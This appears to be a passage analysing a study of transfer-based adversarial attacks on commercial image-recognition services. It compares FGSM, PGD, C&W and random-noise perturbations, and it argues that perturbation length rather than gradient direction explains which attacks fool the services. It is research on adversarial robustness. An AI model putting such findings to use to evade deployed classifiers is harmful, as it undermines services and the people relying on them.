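| Attack | Kind | Misclassification | Matching |
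|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Single-step | +7.3 | +2.1 |
| R+FGSM | Single-step after a random change | 0.0 | +2.4 |
| PGD | Iterative | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| Step-LLC | Single-step | +7.8 | −1.0 |
| LLC | Iterative | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| DeepFool | Smallest perturbation | −5.0 | +1.5 |
| C&W | Smallest perturbation | −4.7 | −2.6 |

FGSM beat PGD by seven points on misclassification, but the two were level on matching. The study concludes that single-step attacks transfer better and that the gradient at the original image is probably the most transferable information. R+FGSM doesn't fit that conclusion well, because it also takes a single gradient step but did no better than PGD.

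Perturbation length fits the results better. Ranking the attacks by average L2 length gives roughly the same order as ranking them by misclassification rate. The largest pixel change correlated much less closely with misclassification than L2 length did, at 0.41 or less. In R+FGSM, the random change and the gradient step partly cancel, which leaves a shorter perturbation than FGSM's. PGD may have had too few or too small steps to use its whole budget, as in the ten-step experiments on ImageNet. That would explain why it did worse on misclassification while remaining competitive on matching, where the direction of the change should matter more. Length is a likely explanation, but establishing it would require comparing the attacks at equal length.

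Another experiment in the study suggests that the gradient matters even less. It changed every pixel value by +0.1 or −0.1 at random and tried up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the surrogate. The table compares the resulting misclassification rates with those the regression implies for FGSM, using a surrogate without pretraining or extra training data.

| Service | FGSM, from the regression | Random changes |
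|---|---|---|
| Google | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Amazon | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| Baidu | 26.9% | 36.7% |
| Alibaba | 14.0% | 25.4% |

The random patterns did at least as well as FGSM on all four services, apparently under the same L∞ limit. A change of 0.1 is 25.5 brightness levels, well above the usual 16. At that size, a label may be missing only because the image has become too noisy, an objection that *Shared Vulnerabilities* raises against large budgets. The misclassification results are therefore weak evidence that single-step attacks find better directions.

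With VGG surrogates, FGSM was 15 points ahead of PGD on misclassification, about twice its lead with ResNets. This is the third set of experiments in which a VGG surrogate favoured FGSM, after those by Wu and colleagues and by Hsain and colleagues.

Adversarial training of the surrogate made little difference on these services. It raised misclassification of objects by about one point and lowered the success rates for gender by about two. Deeper surrogates were not consistently better. VGG-16 did about eight points better than VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-19, which were practically equal.

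Attacks on the services succeeded more often when the surrogate was more confident in the wrong class, measured as the gap in probability between that class and the runner-up. The same gap measured in logits showed no clear relation to success. C&W's margin κ sets the logit gap, so the probability gap is a better measure than κ for comparing examples from different surrogates.
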